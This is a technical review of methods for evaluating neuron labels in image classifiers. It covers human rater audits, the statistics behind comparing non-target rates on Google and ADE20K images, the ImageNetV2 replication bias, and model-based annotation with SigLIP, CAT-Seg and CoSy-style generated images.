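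The team used two kinds of starting probability. The first was 5% for every image, though the exact value hardly mattered between 2% and 20%, because correlation doesn't depend on the overall scale of the annotations. The second came from SigLIP's estimate for each image. This gave more accurate results at the study's budget, but it also gives SigLIP a lot of influence over the final annotations. If SigLIP's estimate for a crosswalk is 0.1%, three unanimous yes answers raise the probability to only 3.6%. So if SigLIP can't recognise some kind of crosswalk, its low estimates would outweigh the correct answers of people who can.

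Bayesian pooling also treats the raters' mistakes as independent. If a ladder-shaped shadow fools all three raters, their agreement still counts as strong evidence of a ladder. The team tried a version in which the error rate varies from picture to picture, but it did slightly worse than the simple one, possibly because even nine ratings are too few to tell how hard a picture is.

### Savings and remaining error

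The savings shrank between the two versions of the study.

| | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Measured rater error | 13% | 23% |
| Saving from choosing images | about 30 times | about 13 times |
| Saving from pooling ratings | about 5 times | about 3 times |
| Combined saving | about 150 times | about 40 times |
| Cost of the large study | $720 instead of $108,000 | $2,160 instead of about $90,000 |

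The savings depend on both choosing informative images and pooling the ratings with a Bayesian method. In a simulation with 23% rater error, random images with a majority vote required 40 times as many ratings as the full method to reach the same accuracy. Random images with Bayesian pooling still required 25 times as many. Pooling saves less than half the ratings when most images are uninformative, but about two-thirds when the images are well chosen.

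For the large study, the team chose 180 images per neuron label and three raters per image, at a cost of $2.16. Its tests suggested that a small budget is better spent on more images with fewer ratings each, and a large budget on fewer images with more ratings each.

At this size, the expected error in a correlation is about 20% with SigLIP's starting probabilities and 25% with the uniform 5%. With a 20% error, a true correlation of 0.20 would typically come out as about 0.16 or 0.24. That is good enough to compare labelling methods over a hundred neurons, since much of the error averages out. It is less satisfactory for checking whether one particular label is right, and someone doing that should probably spend more than two dollars on the label.

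### Which labelling method won?

The large study covered 100 random neurons from a late layer of ResNet-50 and 100 from ViT-B-16, two networks with different designs, both trained on ImageNet. An automatic pre-test with SigLIP had eliminated Network Dissection and MILAN. The researchers caution that Network Dissection might do better on earlier layers or on networks trained on scenes, which suit its image set.

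Five methods remained. CLIP-Dissect appeared earlier. INVERT chooses the category with the highest AUC. Describe-and-Dissect has language models describe the most strongly activating images, and MAIA is a language-model agent that can also generate and edit test pictures. Linear Explanations normally describes a neuron by a weighted sum, such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat, but here it could use only one concept. These are the average correlations between the activations and the pooled ratings:

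| Method | ResNet-50, uniform 5% | ResNet-50, SigLIP | ViT-B-16, uniform 5% | ViT-B-16, SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.126 | 0.180 | 0.102 | 0.245 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.102 | 0.136 | 0.093 | 0.157 |
| INVERT | 0.098 | 0.147 | 0.064 | 0.117 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.101 | 0.118 | 0.069 | 0.090 |
| MAIA | 0.088 | 0.099 | 0.056 | 0.126 |

Linear Explanations came first in every column. The team attributes this to its being the only method designed to fit the whole range of activations. The two methods based on language models mainly use the strongest activations, and their descriptions tend to be too specific.

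The size of Linear Explanations' lead is less certain. Linear Explanations used SigLIP's guesses to find its labels, so a score that starts from those guesses favours it. When the score starts from the uniform 5% instead, its lead over CLIP-Dissect could be due to chance (p = 0.06 for ResNet-50 and 0.43 for ViT-B-16), but its lead over the other three methods remains statistically significant.

The absolute scores are even less reliable. The ViT-B-16 score for Linear Explanations more than doubles when SigLIP supplies the starting probabilities, although the neurons, labels and human ratings are the same. The raters also agreed less than in the test with ImageNet concepts, with a kappa of 0.27 for the ResNet-50 labels and 0.19 for the ViT-B-16 labels. Some of the disagreement came from the labels. For example, MAIA sometimes labelled a neuron "Undetermined Selectivity", which raters can't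 look for in a photograph.

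## What does a comparison with a curated benchmark show?

Besides auditing a single image set, one can run the same neuron on a second set that people have annotated and compare the rates. Dalal and colleagues did this with ADE20K and concluded that the rates they had measured on Google images hold up or improve. Their tables support this at low thresholds but not at high ones, and cleaner annotations are only one of several possible reasons for the lower rates.

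### The error-margin study

In 2024, Dalal and colleagues took the logic program's three best labels for each neuron and measured target and non-target rates on Google pictures. They kept the labels with a target rate above 80% at a threshold of zero, which left 33 concepts. For five of these, including "road" and "skyscraper", several neurons shared the label, and a picture counted only if every neuron in the group fired.

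The team then measured the non-target rates again on 1,050 randomly chosen ADE20K images. Because ADE20K's annotations are incomplete, they paid Mechanical Turk workers to add to them. They split the images into 35 batches of 30, and five people worked on each batch, ticking which of the 33 concepts applied to each image. At $5 a person, this cost $875 before fees. Each batch was expected to take a person 40 minutes, or about 2.4 seconds for each combination of image and concept.

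The team hypothesised that non-target rates on ADE20K would be similar to or lower than those on Google pictures. They used the Mann–Whitney test to check this for each concept at thresholds of zero, 20%, 40% and 60% of the neuron's maximum activation. Of the 33 concepts, 13 passed at zero, 15 at 20%, 21 at 40% and 23 at 60%. The team concluded that the Google error estimates "hold, or are even bettered by, the ADE20K images". In their 2026 restatement, Dalal and colleagues add that the margins are reliable and generalise to other image sets.

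### What the passing concepts have in common

The comparison doesn't show a lower rate on ADE20K. The next table compares the team's counts with the published rates. Its last column gives the results of repeating the team's follow-up test, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, on all 33 concepts. This test ranks the differences between paired values by size and checks whether those in one direction outweigh those in the other.

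| Threshold | Average non-target rate, Google | Average, ADE20K | Concepts with a lower rate on ADE20K | Concepts that passed | Passed despite a higher rate on ADE20K | Wilcoxon p, all 33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 32% | 28 | 13 | 0 | below 0.0001 |
| 20% | 26% | 16% | 28 | 15 | 2 | below 0.0001 |
| 40% | 7.7% | 6.4% | 18 | 21 | 8 | 0.10 |
| 60% | 1.5% | 1.4% | 15 | 23 | 11 | 0.5 |

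As the threshold rises, more concepts pass, but fewer have a lower rate on ADE20K than on Google pictures. "Cross_walk" passes at the 40% threshold with a p-value of 0.0006, although its rate is 1.5% on Google pictures and 9.8% on ADE20K. A one-sided test of how often the neuron fires could not give that result. Perhaps the test compared the activations themselves, or ignored the direction of the difference.

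Failing the test doesn't count against a concept either, since similar rates are part of the hypothesis. At 20%, "slope" fails even though its rate is 30.0% on both sets. A better test would set a tolerance in advance, such as two percentage points, and check whether the ADE20K rate could plausibly exceed the Google rate by more than that.

The team ran the Wilcoxon test only on concepts that had already passed. Pooling all four thresholds, they got a p-value of 0.0000006 from 72 of the 132 comparisons. This selection made little difference overall, since the ADE20K rate is lower in 71% of the selected comparisons and 67% of all of them. But it mattered at the 40% threshold, where the p-value is 0.048 for the selected concepts and 0.10 for all 33. At the 60% threshold, the p-value is 0.058 even for the selected concepts, although the team describes the result as significant at every threshold.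 All these p-values are too low, because some neurons appear under several concepts.

The non-target rates are lower on ADE20K at thresholds of zero and 20%. At 60% there is no overall difference, and the rates are higher on ADE20K for some concepts and lower for others.

### Why would the rates be lower on ADE20K?

The explanation that suits the team best is that some of Google's supposed non-target images do show the concept, while the extra annotations on ADE20K removed such images. We can work out how many there would have to be. If a share β of the non-target images show the concept, then

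measured non-target rate = (1 − β) × true non-target rate + β × target rate.

At a threshold of zero, neuron 43, labelled "central_reservation", fires on 85.0% of Google's non-target images and 44.9% of ADE20K's. If the ADE20K figure is the true one and the neuron fires on every central reservation, β would have to be 73%, meaning that nearly three-quarters of Google's non-target images show a central reservation. That can't be the case, because most of the other searches were for things like soap dispensers and saucepans. For "cross_walk", whose rates are 28.2% and 21.5%, a quite believable β of about 10% would be enough to explain the difference.

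Errors in the workers' annotations may also have lowered the ADE20K rates. The published percentages for "building and dome" at the three lower thresholds are 26.16984%, 5.892548% and 0.866551%. These correspond to 151, 34 and 5 images out of 577, the only total up to 1,050 that fits. If the team used all 1,050 images, the other 473, or 45%, counted as showing a building and a dome, which can't be right for an ordinary collection of photographs. Presumably workers ticked the box for buildings without domes. The papers don't explain how many of the five workers had to tick a concept for it to count.

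These false annotations would have made the neuron label look more accurate, because neuron 0 responds to at least some buildings and the annotations took buildings without domes out of the non-target group. The neuron's non-target rate for "building and dome" fell from 78.2% on Google to 26.2% on ADE20K, one of the largest drops in the study. The same effect occurred earlier with the lookalike crosswalks, which annotators labelled as crosswalks and the neuron also responded to.

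A third reason could be that the team trained the network on ADE20K scenes, so the unfamiliar drawings and product pictures among Google's results may faintly activate many neurons. That would fit the table, where the gap is large when any activation counts and vanishes when only strong ones do. Repeating the study with a network trained on other photographs would help test this.

The two sets also contain different kinds of scene, which probably explains why some concepts go the wrong way:

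| Concept | Threshold | Google | ADE20K |
|---|---|---|---|
| buffet | 0 | 32.7% | 40.1% |
| buffet | 20% | 12.4% | 25.8% |
| cross_walk | 0 | 28.2% | 21.5% |
| cross_walk | 20% | 6.8% | 16.4% |
| cross_walk | 60% | 0.5% | 2.9% |

Chance can't explain the difference for "cross_walk" at 20%. The ADE20K rate comes from 787 images, so its 95% interval runs from about 14% to 19%. But neuron 1 also fired, at a threshold of zero, on 92% of the pictures from a search for "Street Scene". By the same arithmetic, the workers marked 38% of the ADE20K images as showing a road, so a neuron that responds to streets would have many chances to fire on that sample. Neuron 62, labelled "buffet", fired on 95% of the pictures for "Dining Room", and dining rooms are one of the ten scenes the network learned to classify.

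Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that the neurons behave somewhat differently on the two sets, but argue that this strengthens their findings because the results are significant even so. This argument is hard to accept when the "cross_walk" rate at 60% is more than five times as high on ADE20K as on the Google images. Someone relying on the Google margin would have expected about four false alarms in the 787 images, but there were 23.

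The comparison also leaves out the target rates on ADE20K. A neuron that responded less to everything in ADE20K, including real crosswalks, would have a lower non-target rate and so look better.

### How often is a firing neuron wrong?

Even a non-target rate that carried over perfectly would not be the chance that a detection is wrong, because that chance also depends on the base rate, as the "buffet" example near the start showed. Odds make it easy to compare concepts. With b for the base rate, the odds that a picture shows the concept are b/(1 − b) beforehand, and when the neuron fires they become

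b/(1 − b) × target rate / non-target rate.

At a threshold of zero, the "buffet" neuron fires on 83.6% of target pictures and 32.7% of non-target pictures, so its firing multiplies the odds that a picture shows a buffet by 2.6. If 1% of pictures show a buffet, the odds rise from 1:99 to 2.6:99, and about 97% of the pictures on which the neuron fires have no buffet.

| Concept (Google rates, threshold zero) | Firing multiplies the odds by | Wrong at a base rate of 50% | Wrong at 10% | Wrong at 1% |
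|---|---|---|---|---|
| central_reservation | 1.1 | 47% | 89% | 99% |
| buffet | 2.6 | 28% | 78% | 97% |
| cross_walk | 3.1 | 24% | 74% | 97% |
| open_fireplace and coffee_table | 5.4 | 16% | 62% | 95% |
| skyscraper (four neurons together) | 6.2 | 14% | 59% | 94% |

Combining neurons helps, but far from enough for a concept with a base rate of 1%. Three of the four skyscraper neurons each fire on 52% to 70% of non-target images, while all four fire together on only 13% of non-target images and 81% of skyscraper images. To be wrong no more than 10% of the times it fires, a detector for a concept with a 1% base rate would have to multiply the odds that the concept is present by 891. If it fired on 90% of target images, it could fire on only about 0.1% of non-target images.

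Some of the rates at the 60% threshold come close to that, but the study has no target rates at that threshold, so the multiplier is unknown. For "cross_walk" we can calculate the best case, in which the neuron exceeds 60% of its maximum on every crosswalk. At a base rate of 1%, the match rate would then be 66% with Google's non-target rate and only 26% with ADE20K's. The two non-target rates differ by only 2.4 percentage points, but that is enough to change whether most of the images that activate the neuron above the threshold show a crosswalk.

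### Separating annotation errors from image differences

When two image sets give different rates, the annotations may be worse in one of them, or the pictures may differ. Auditing only the Google set can't settle this, because the ADE20K annotations may be wrong as well. The following design checks both:

1. Choose the threshold, the written definition of the concept and the number of images before looking at any results.
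2. Draw random samples of target and non-target images from both sets. Leave out any ADE20K images used to train the network or to find the label.
3. Mix the samples together and audit them as before, this time also hiding which set each image came from.
4. Calculate the target and non-target rates for each set from the original annotations.
5. Remove the images whose annotations the raters found to be wrong, and calculate the rates again.
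6. Split the remaining images by kind of scene, and compare like with like.

The change between steps 4 and 5 comes from annotation errors. Any remaining gap between the sets comes from differences in the pictures, chance or the raters' own mistakes. Here is an invented example for the non-target images of a "crosswalk" neuron, at a threshold of 20% of its maximum activation.

| Non-target images (invented data) | Google | ADE20K | Gap |
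|---|---|---|---|
| Rate before the audit | 120 of 1,000 = 12.0% | 60 of 1,000 = 6.0% | 6.0 points |
| Images found to show a crosswalk | 50, of which 45 fire | 10, of which 9 fire | |
| Rate after removing them | 75 of 950 = 7.9% | 51 of 990 = 5.2% | 2.7 points |
| Streets only | 66 of 300 = 22% | 44 of 200 = 22% | 0 |
| Everything else | 9 of 650 = 1.4% | 7 of 790 = 0.9% | 0.5 points |

Missing annotations account for 3.3 of the 6.0 points. The remaining 2.7 points have a 95% interval of roughly 0.5 to 4.9, so they are probably not just chance. The last two rows explain them, because the neuron responds to streets the same way in both sets and Google's sample has more streets. If the rate for streets had still differed, familiarity would have been a plausible explanation, and the next step would have been to test a network trained on other pictures.

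If the 50 images with newly found crosswalks are kept instead of removed, it is better to give them their own target rate than to add them to the target group. A crosswalk in the background of a picture of a fire hydrant is a different test from one that fills the frame.

Tsipras and colleagues made a before-and-after comparison of this kind within ImageNet. Networks matched the recorded class much less often on photographs with several objects than on photographs with one. The difference essentially disappeared when the team accepted a label for any object in the photograph as correct. Photographs with several objects had looked harder mainly because only one of the objects was recorded.

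### ImageNetV2 and the cost of noisy matching

The best-known attempt to compare an image set with a copy of itself shows how a careful comparison can still go wrong. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues repeated the process that had produced ImageNet's validation set. They collected new photographs uploaded to Flickr in about the same period, and Mechanical Turk workers picked out those that showed each class. The resulting 10,000 images are known as ImageNetV2. Every network they tested was less accurate on the new images, most by 11 to 14 percentage points, and the best one fell from 83% to 72%.

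Recht and colleagues found little sign that years of tuning had fitted the networks to the old test images, because the networks ranked in almost the same order on the new images and the better ones lost slightly less accuracy. The researchers concluded that the new images were a little harder.

Their evidence was an experiment that compared three ways of choosing images from the same pool. They measured each image's selection frequency, which is the share of workers who agreed that it showed the class. They also removed wrongly annotated images by hand.

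| How the images were chosen | Average selection frequency | Change in average accuracy from the original set |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original set's selection frequencies | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Selection frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The ten highest in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

All three sets had correct annotations and came from the same website, yet average accuracy varied by about 14 points. A neuron's target rate could presumably shift in the same way if one set of crosswalk pictures were clearer than another.

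The first of the three sets is the standard ImageNetV2, whose selection frequencies were supposed to match the original ImageNet's. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) showed that they didn't. Recht's team had estimated each selection frequency from about ten workers, so the estimates were noisy. The unfiltered Flickr pool also contained many unclear pictures. A Flickr picture that scored 0.75 was therefore more likely than an original ImageNet picture with the same score to be an unclear one that had scored too high by chance.

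Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching two piles of coins. One pile has rigged coins that always land heads, and the other has fair coins. If you flip every coin ten times and keep only the fair coins that land heads each time, their results will match those of the rigged coins, but they will still land tails about half the time on later flips.

In a simplified model with made-up distributions, the share of the unfiltered pool that ends up in the matched set is 4/(n + 4), where n is the number of workers per image. The share is 29% for ten workers and 9% for forty, and it keeps falling as workers are added but never reaches zero.

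Forty new workers then rated each image, with original and new images mixed in the same grids. The original images had an average selection frequency of 85.2% and the new ones 80.7%, whereas in the earlier ratings the new images had been ahead by 73% to 71%. Adjusting for the new ratings cut the average accuracy drop from 11.7 points to 5.7, and correcting for the remaining noise in those ratings cut it to 3.6 ± 1.5 points. Noise in the matching therefore accounted for about 70% of the apparent drop.

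The same problem arises when Google pictures are matched to ADE20K pictures on how clear the crosswalk looks. If the Google pool has more unclear pictures, the matched ones will be less clear than they were rated, and the neuron will seem to do worse on them. The remedy is to choose the images using one set of ratings, then check the match using a new set from people who see both sources mixed together.

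Later work has looked at the annotations instead. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* tested 315 networks and attributes the drop in accuracy to images with several valid classes. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) found that 48% of ImageNetV2 images contain two or more classes. This figure can't be compared directly with Volkov's 33% for the original set, because the two audits used different procedures. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* also cites a single team's estimates from 1,000 images in each set, which were much closer, at 34.4% and 30.0%. A 4.4-point difference in how common such images are can't by itself produce an accuracy drop of nearly 12 points.

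That estimate came from *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, by Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, which used a design close to the one above. Trained people annotated 40,000 images from the two sets with every class that applied. Five trained people then took the same 1,000-class test as the networks. They were equally accurate on both sets, while every network still did worse on ImageNetV2. On the 590 classes of objects, the best person beat the best network by 4% on the original images and 10% on the new ones. Better annotations therefore didn't remove the whole gap, and the rest came from a difference between the pictures that affected networks but not careful people. If the same holds for neurons, raters could find nothing wrong with either of two sets of crosswalk photographs and still be unable to predict that the neuron will fire less often on one of them.

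## Can models supply the annotations or the images?

Checking one neuron label costs only two dollars, but networks have thousands of neurons, and careful raters cost more than Mechanical Turk workers. Researchers have therefore tried using models to judge whether an image shows a concept, to outline where the concept appears, or to generate images of it. Models are good at telling clearly different concepts apart but much worse at distinguishing "dog" from a breed of dog. Tests on generated images rarely penalise a label for being too narrow.

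### Neurons with a known answer

Researchers can first test a source of annotations on neurons whose correct label they already know. The last layer of a network trained on ImageNet has one neuron for each of the 1,000 classes, and training pushes each neuron to respond to its own class. If the annotations are decent, the label "goldfish" should score higher than "teapot" for the goldfish neuron.

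Oikarinen and colleagues turned this idea into a measure called meta-AUPRC. They pair every neuron with every candidate concept, about a million pairs for ImageNet, and score each pair with a metric such as correlation. They then rank the pairs from the highest score to the lowest. At each correct pair, they calculate the share of pairs up to that point that are correct, and the meta-AUPRC is the average of these shares. If there were three correct pairs, ranked first, second and fourth, it would be (1 + 1 + 3/4)/3 = 0.92. A perfect ranking gives 1, and random scores give a result close to 0.

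The experiment was meant to compare scores, but its appendix tests the same neurons with annotations from two sources, so the results also compare the sources. One source is the classes recorded in the image set, and the other is SigLIP, the image-text model that helped choose pictures for human raters. In the middle pair of columns, the team added 400 neurons for broader categories, such as "dog", and added those categories to the candidates.

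| Score | ImageNet classes, recorded | ImageNet classes, SigLIP | With broader categories, recorded | With broader categories, SigLIP | Places365, recorded | Places365, SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| AUPRC | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| IoU | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| Target rate | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
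| Match rate | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.08 | 0.58 | 0.96 | 0.76 |
| AUC | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.69 |

SigLIP does almost as well as the record when the candidates are 1,000 separate classes. It does much worse than the record when the candidates overlap or when the images are scenes, where neighbouring categories can look very similar.

The only improvement, in the match rate, is probably an accident. Every image of a beagle is also an image of a dog, so if the annotations are consistent, "dog" gets at least as high a match rate as "beagle" for the beagle neuron, and the test can't identify "beagle" as the right label. SigLIP presumably misses some dogs when asked for "dog", which gives "beagle" the higher match rate.

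AUPRC is the best metric in all three tests with SigLIP's annotations, ahead of correlation. This may be because AUPRC depends only on how SigLIP ranks the pictures, so it doesn't matter if SigLIP's probabilities are too high or too low overall.

The gap between the two sources probably overstates SigLIP's errors. These output neurons have learned some of the record's quirks, so this comparison counts against SigLIP when it is right about a picture and the record is wrong.

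The results may not carry over to hidden neurons either, as Oikarinen and colleagues caution. A class name fits an output neuron, but a hidden neuron may respond to a texture or half an object that no short phrase describes. The appendix also has results for bird attributes, but its two bird tests use different networks, and it describes the annotations for one test as human in one place and as SigLIP's in another.

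SigLIP dates from 2023, and current models that take both images and text are much stronger, so a newer annotator would probably do better. This is easy to check beforehand on neurons whose correct label is known. The test would ideally use overlapping candidate labels, since even SigLIP has little trouble with separate classes.

A model that recognises a concept very well can still be a poor annotator if the concept is rare. Suppose a model scores a picture with a crosswalk above one without 99% of the time (an AUC of 0.99), and its scores for the two groups follow bell curves of equal width. A cutoff that catches 90% of the crosswalk pictures will also flag about 2.2% of the others. In a set of 50,000 images, 50 of which contain crosswalks, the model would correctly flag 45 and wrongly flag about 1,100. Only about 4% of the flagged images would contain a crosswalk, so even a perfect crosswalk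 neuron would have a target rate of about 4%. Using the model's probabilities instead of yes/no answers helps, as it does with human ratings.

### SigLIP against human raters

Hidden neurons have no known correct label, but people and the model can judge the same labels. In the 2025 version of their rater study, Oikarinen and colleagues scored eight labelling methods with SigLIP alone, then had people judge the best five. The table shows the average correlations. The "people" columns pool the ratings without SigLIP's estimates, though SigLIP still influenced which pictures the raters saw.

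| Method | ResNet-50, SigLIP | ResNet-50, people | ViT-B-16, SigLIP | ViT-B-16, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.241 | 0.178 | 0.297 | 0.151 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.190 | 0.150 | 0.185 | 0.123 |
| INVERT | 0.187 | 0.126 | 0.134 | 0.077 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.153 | 0.158 | 0.105 | 0.067 |
| MAIA | 0.140 | 0.122 | 0.150 | 0.094 |

The team concluded that the methods' ranking stayed stable and that this supports scoring with SigLIP. The ranking is identical for ViT-B-16. For ResNet-50, Describe-and-Dissect rises from fourth to second when people judge, although its lead over CLIP-Dissect is well within the margin of error. In the 2026 version, which used more images and raters, Describe-and-Dissect dropped to third on ResNet-50, but MAIA came last on ViT-B-16 instead of third.

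SigLIP therefore seems reliable for finding the best method but not for ranking the rest. These results are also averages over a hundred or more neurons, so they don't show how often SigLIP and people agree about a particular label, which somebody checking a "crosswalk" neuron needs to know.

### Outlines from a segmentation model

Network Dissection requires annotations showing where each concept appears in an image, and drawing these outlines by hand is slow. Open-vocabulary segmentation models can draw them for any list of words. In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, La Rosa and Gilpin use one called CAT-Seg to label each pixel with the most likely concept on the list. They then search for the combination of concepts, joined by "and", "or" or "and not", whose outlined area best overlaps the neuron's activations.

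They compared this with ADE20K's human outlines on 512 neurons of a scene network, using the same five activation ranges as before.

| Activation range | IoU, human outlines | IoU, model outlines | Concepts in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.219 | 0.212 | 86% |
| Second | 0.132 | 0.130 | 91% |
| Third | 0.102 | 0.105 | 82% |
| Fourth | 0.083 | 0.090 | 70% |
| Highest | 0.070 | 0.079 | 56% |

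La Rosa and Gilpin see no significant loss of quality from using model outlines. But they computed each label's IoU with the same outlines they used to choose the label. CAT-Seg's higher IoU in the top range could mean that it outlines objects more completely than people do, or that it and the scene network confuse the same things. Choosing the labels with one set of outlines and scoring them with the other would help separate these explanations.

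The labels differ most in the highest range, which people usually care about most. Many of the differences are harmless, such as "CD player" and "video player" for what is probably the same object. A few are mistakes by the model, which often labels vertical tanks as arcade machines. In that range, 19% of all concepts belong to mismatched pairs that seldom or never appear together in the activating pictures, so these pairs are unlikely to be different names for the same object.

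The participants who rated the bird network's labels also rated these, and they didn't prefer the human outlines. Both versions scored 3.53 out of 5 for how many of the concepts appeared in the activated regions, and the model version scored slightly higher for how specific and relevant the concepts were. But like most such ratings, these covered only pictures on which the neuron is active.

The choice of segmentation model matters somewhat. Four of the five models tested had an average IoU of 0.075 to 0.082 in the highest range, and the fifth had 0.064. Scores varied more on bird photographs, from 0.042 to 0.077, but the word list had been tuned for CAT-Seg, which scored highest.

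The word list itself can also cause errors. If it includes "crosswalk" but nothing that fits a striped awning, a model that must label every pixel may label the awning a crosswalk. Those errors would fall on lookalikes, which do the most to make a wrong label seem correct. Missing words are at least easy to add, whereas with human outlines somebody would have to go back through the pictures. One neuron seemed to respond to shop windows, for which ADE20K has no label, so both methods gave it labels such as "trade name". La Rosa and Gilpin added the missing words, ran the segmentation again and got a higher IoU.

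### How CoSy draws its target images

Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, use an image generator to supply the target images. The name is short for "concept synthesis", and the test has three steps:

1. Put the neuron label into a prompt such as "realistic photo of a close up of" and generate 50 pictures.
2. Run the network on these pictures and on a control set of real photographs, usually the validation images of the collection the network was trained on. For neurons that produce a grid of numbers, take the average.
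3. Compare the two groups of activations.

CoSy uses two scores for the comparison. One is AUC, with the generated pictures as the target images and the control pictures as the non-target images. The other is the mean activation difference:

MAD = (mean on generated pictures − mean on control pictures) / standard deviation on control pictures.

A MAD of 5 means that the generated pictures excite the neuron, on average, five standard deviations more than the control pictures do.

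*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) adapts an earlier test of this kind so that it doesn't need control photographs. The adapted test generates pictures for every candidate label and scores the neuron's own label by the neuron's average response to its pictures. Scores are scaled so that the candidate with the weakest response gets 0 and the one with the strongest gets 1. A mediocre label can therefore score 1 if the other candidates are worse.

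### Do the generated pictures work?

To choose a prompt and a generator, Kopf and colleagues generated 50 pictures for each of 50 ImageNet classes, using five prompts and two generators, Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) and Stable Cascade. They compared the pictures with real photographs of the same class by measuring the cosine similarity between their representations in CLIP, an image-text model. The close-up prompt with SDXL scored highest, at 0.72, and "a painting of" scored lowest, at 0.64 with both generators. The other three prompts scored between 0.69 and 0.71, so the exact wording hardly mattered unless it asked for a painting. For scenes, the simpler "photo of" worked best.

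With the close-up prompt, SDXL's pictures for one class had an average similarity to each other of 0.89, the highest of the five prompts. This is a drawback because fifty near-identical images of crosswalks in good light are weak evidence about crosswalks in general. *LINE*'s label search partly avoids this problem by varying the camera angle and lighting in its prompts.

Other checks used output neurons with known classes. Generated pictures excited these neurons slightly more than real photographs of the same class, but the two distributions overlapped heavily. Across four networks, the correct class name averaged an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99, while randomly chosen names averaged 0.44 to 0.49. Changing the generator's random seed made almost no difference for the six classes tested.

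These results show that the pipeline works, but telling a correct name from a random one is an easy test. A neuron that responds to streets would also get a high AUC for "crosswalk", because a generator will nearly always draw a street around the crosswalk and few of ImageNet's photographs show empty streets. A harder test would compare the correct name with similar but wrong names.

A low CoSy score can also be due to the image generator rather than the label. MILAN, which writes free-form phrases, had an average AUC between 0.44 and 0.65 on six networks, not much better than guessing. Its labels include "white areas" and "similar patterns", and it isn't obvious what a picture of "similar patterns" should look like. Kopf and colleagues acknowledge the problem but argue that a label ought to be understandable anyway. That argument is fair for "similar patterns" but less fair for "white areas",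 which could accurately describe what a neuron in an early layer responds to.

### Why generated images favour narrow labels

Nobody checks CoSy's control photographs for the concept, so some that show it may go unlabelled, but these missing annotations hardly affect AUC when the concept is rare. When Kopf and colleagues removed the correct class from the control set, the average AUC for the correct names stayed the same to two decimal places. Oikarinen and colleagues object that such a score also fails to detect when a label is too narrow.

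Suppose a hypothetical neuron fires at 20% of its maximum activation on every cat and on nothing else. The control set has 50,000 photographs, including 500 of cats, and 100 of those show black cats. The AUC here depends only on whether the neuron fired, and ties count as half.

| | "cat" | "black cat" |
|---|---|---|
| Generated pictures on which the neuron fires | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| AUC | 0.995 | 0.995 |
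| Match rate on the control photographs | 100% | 20% |
| F1 | 1.00 | 0.33 |

CoSy's AUC and MAD can't distinguish these labels. CoSy would detect a label that is too broad, such as "animal", because most of the generated pictures would show something other than a cat.

F1 shows that the label is too narrow, but calculating it requires annotations for the control photographs. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest getting these from human raters or a model. Human raters needn't cost much, because they only have to judge pictures that make the neuron fire. Checking a random 100 of the 500 would give a match rate for "black cat" of about 20%, give or take seven or eight percentage points.

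A second model could instead annotate every picture, generated and real, so that the prompt no longer serves as the annotation. This would catch some pictures in which the generator drew the wrong thing, but the annotations would again contain a model's errors.

The team also tried combining AUC with its swapped version, which treats the neuron's firing as the truth. On ImageNet's recorded classes and broader categories, the harmonic mean of the two had a meta-AUPRC of 0.90, compared with 0.81 and 0.71 for the two separately. With SigLIP's annotations, the harmonic mean scored 0.66, below the 0.69 of the swapped version alone. The combination wouldn't fix a CoSy test by itself, because the swapped version detects narrow labels only if the control photographs have proper annotations.

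### When one model proposes and judges

Models now often propose neuron labels as well as test them. Suppose a model mistakes striped awnings for crosswalks, and a neuron responds to both. The model will propose "crosswalk" for that neuron and, when checking the label, will count the awnings as crosswalks and confirm it. Testing on new images normally guards against labels that fit by chance, but it doesn't help here because the model makes the same mistake on those images.

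Linear Explanations, which used SigLIP to find its labels, shows how much it might matter when the same model also judges them. With SigLIP as the judge, it beats CLIP-Dissect by 61% on ViT-B-16 and 27% on ResNet-50. With people as judges, the leads are 23% and 19%. It still comes first, so its success isn't due only to using SigLIP for both steps, but judging with SigLIP made its lead look larger.

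Oikarinen and colleagues also scored a version of Linear Explanations that learned from ImageNet's recorded classes instead of SigLIP. On ResNet-50, its average SigLIP score was 0.179, against 0.241 for the SigLIP version. That would put it behind both CLIP-Dissect and INVERT. Some of the difference may reflect a real advantage, because SigLIP can score words that aren't ImageNet classes. People didn't rate the version trained on recorded classes, so we can't tell how much.

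The proposer and the judge can also be too close when they are different models, if they reward the same thing. *LINE* looks for the label whose SDXL pictures excite the neuron most, and CoSy gives high scores to labels whose generated pictures excite the neuron. LINE duly has the best average AUC on all six networks in its comparison. Its SigLIP correlations are also the best on the four networks that weren't trained on scenes. On the two scene networks, however, Describe-and-Dissect does better:

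| Network trained on Places365 | CoSy AUC, LINE | CoSy AUC, Describe-and-Dissect | SigLIP correlation, LINE | SigLIP correlation, Describe-and-Dissect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.051 | 0.064 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.036 | 0.057 |

The correlation gap for ResNet-18 could be chance, but the gap for ResNet-50 probably isn't. Even the ResNet-50 gap doesn't prove that LINE's labels are worse, since SigLIP itself has trouble with scenes. Kopf and colleagues point out that INVERT has a similar advantage in CoSy because it chooses labels by their AUC.

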